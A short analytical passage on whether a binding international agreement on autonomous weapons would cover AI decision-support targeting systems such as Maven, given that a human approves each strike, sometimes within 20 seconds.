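Even a binding agreement might not cover most decision-support systems. A system like Maven seems to fall outside the experts' description if a person approves each strike, however little time that person has. The boundary is uncertain because the description depends on what a combination of components can do. EJIL: Talk! points out that sensors and analytical software might count as parts of an autonomous weapon just because they could supply one with targets. The agreement could therefore cover targeting software that feeds a weapon that fires by itself, but not the same software when an officer has 20 seconds to approve a strike.
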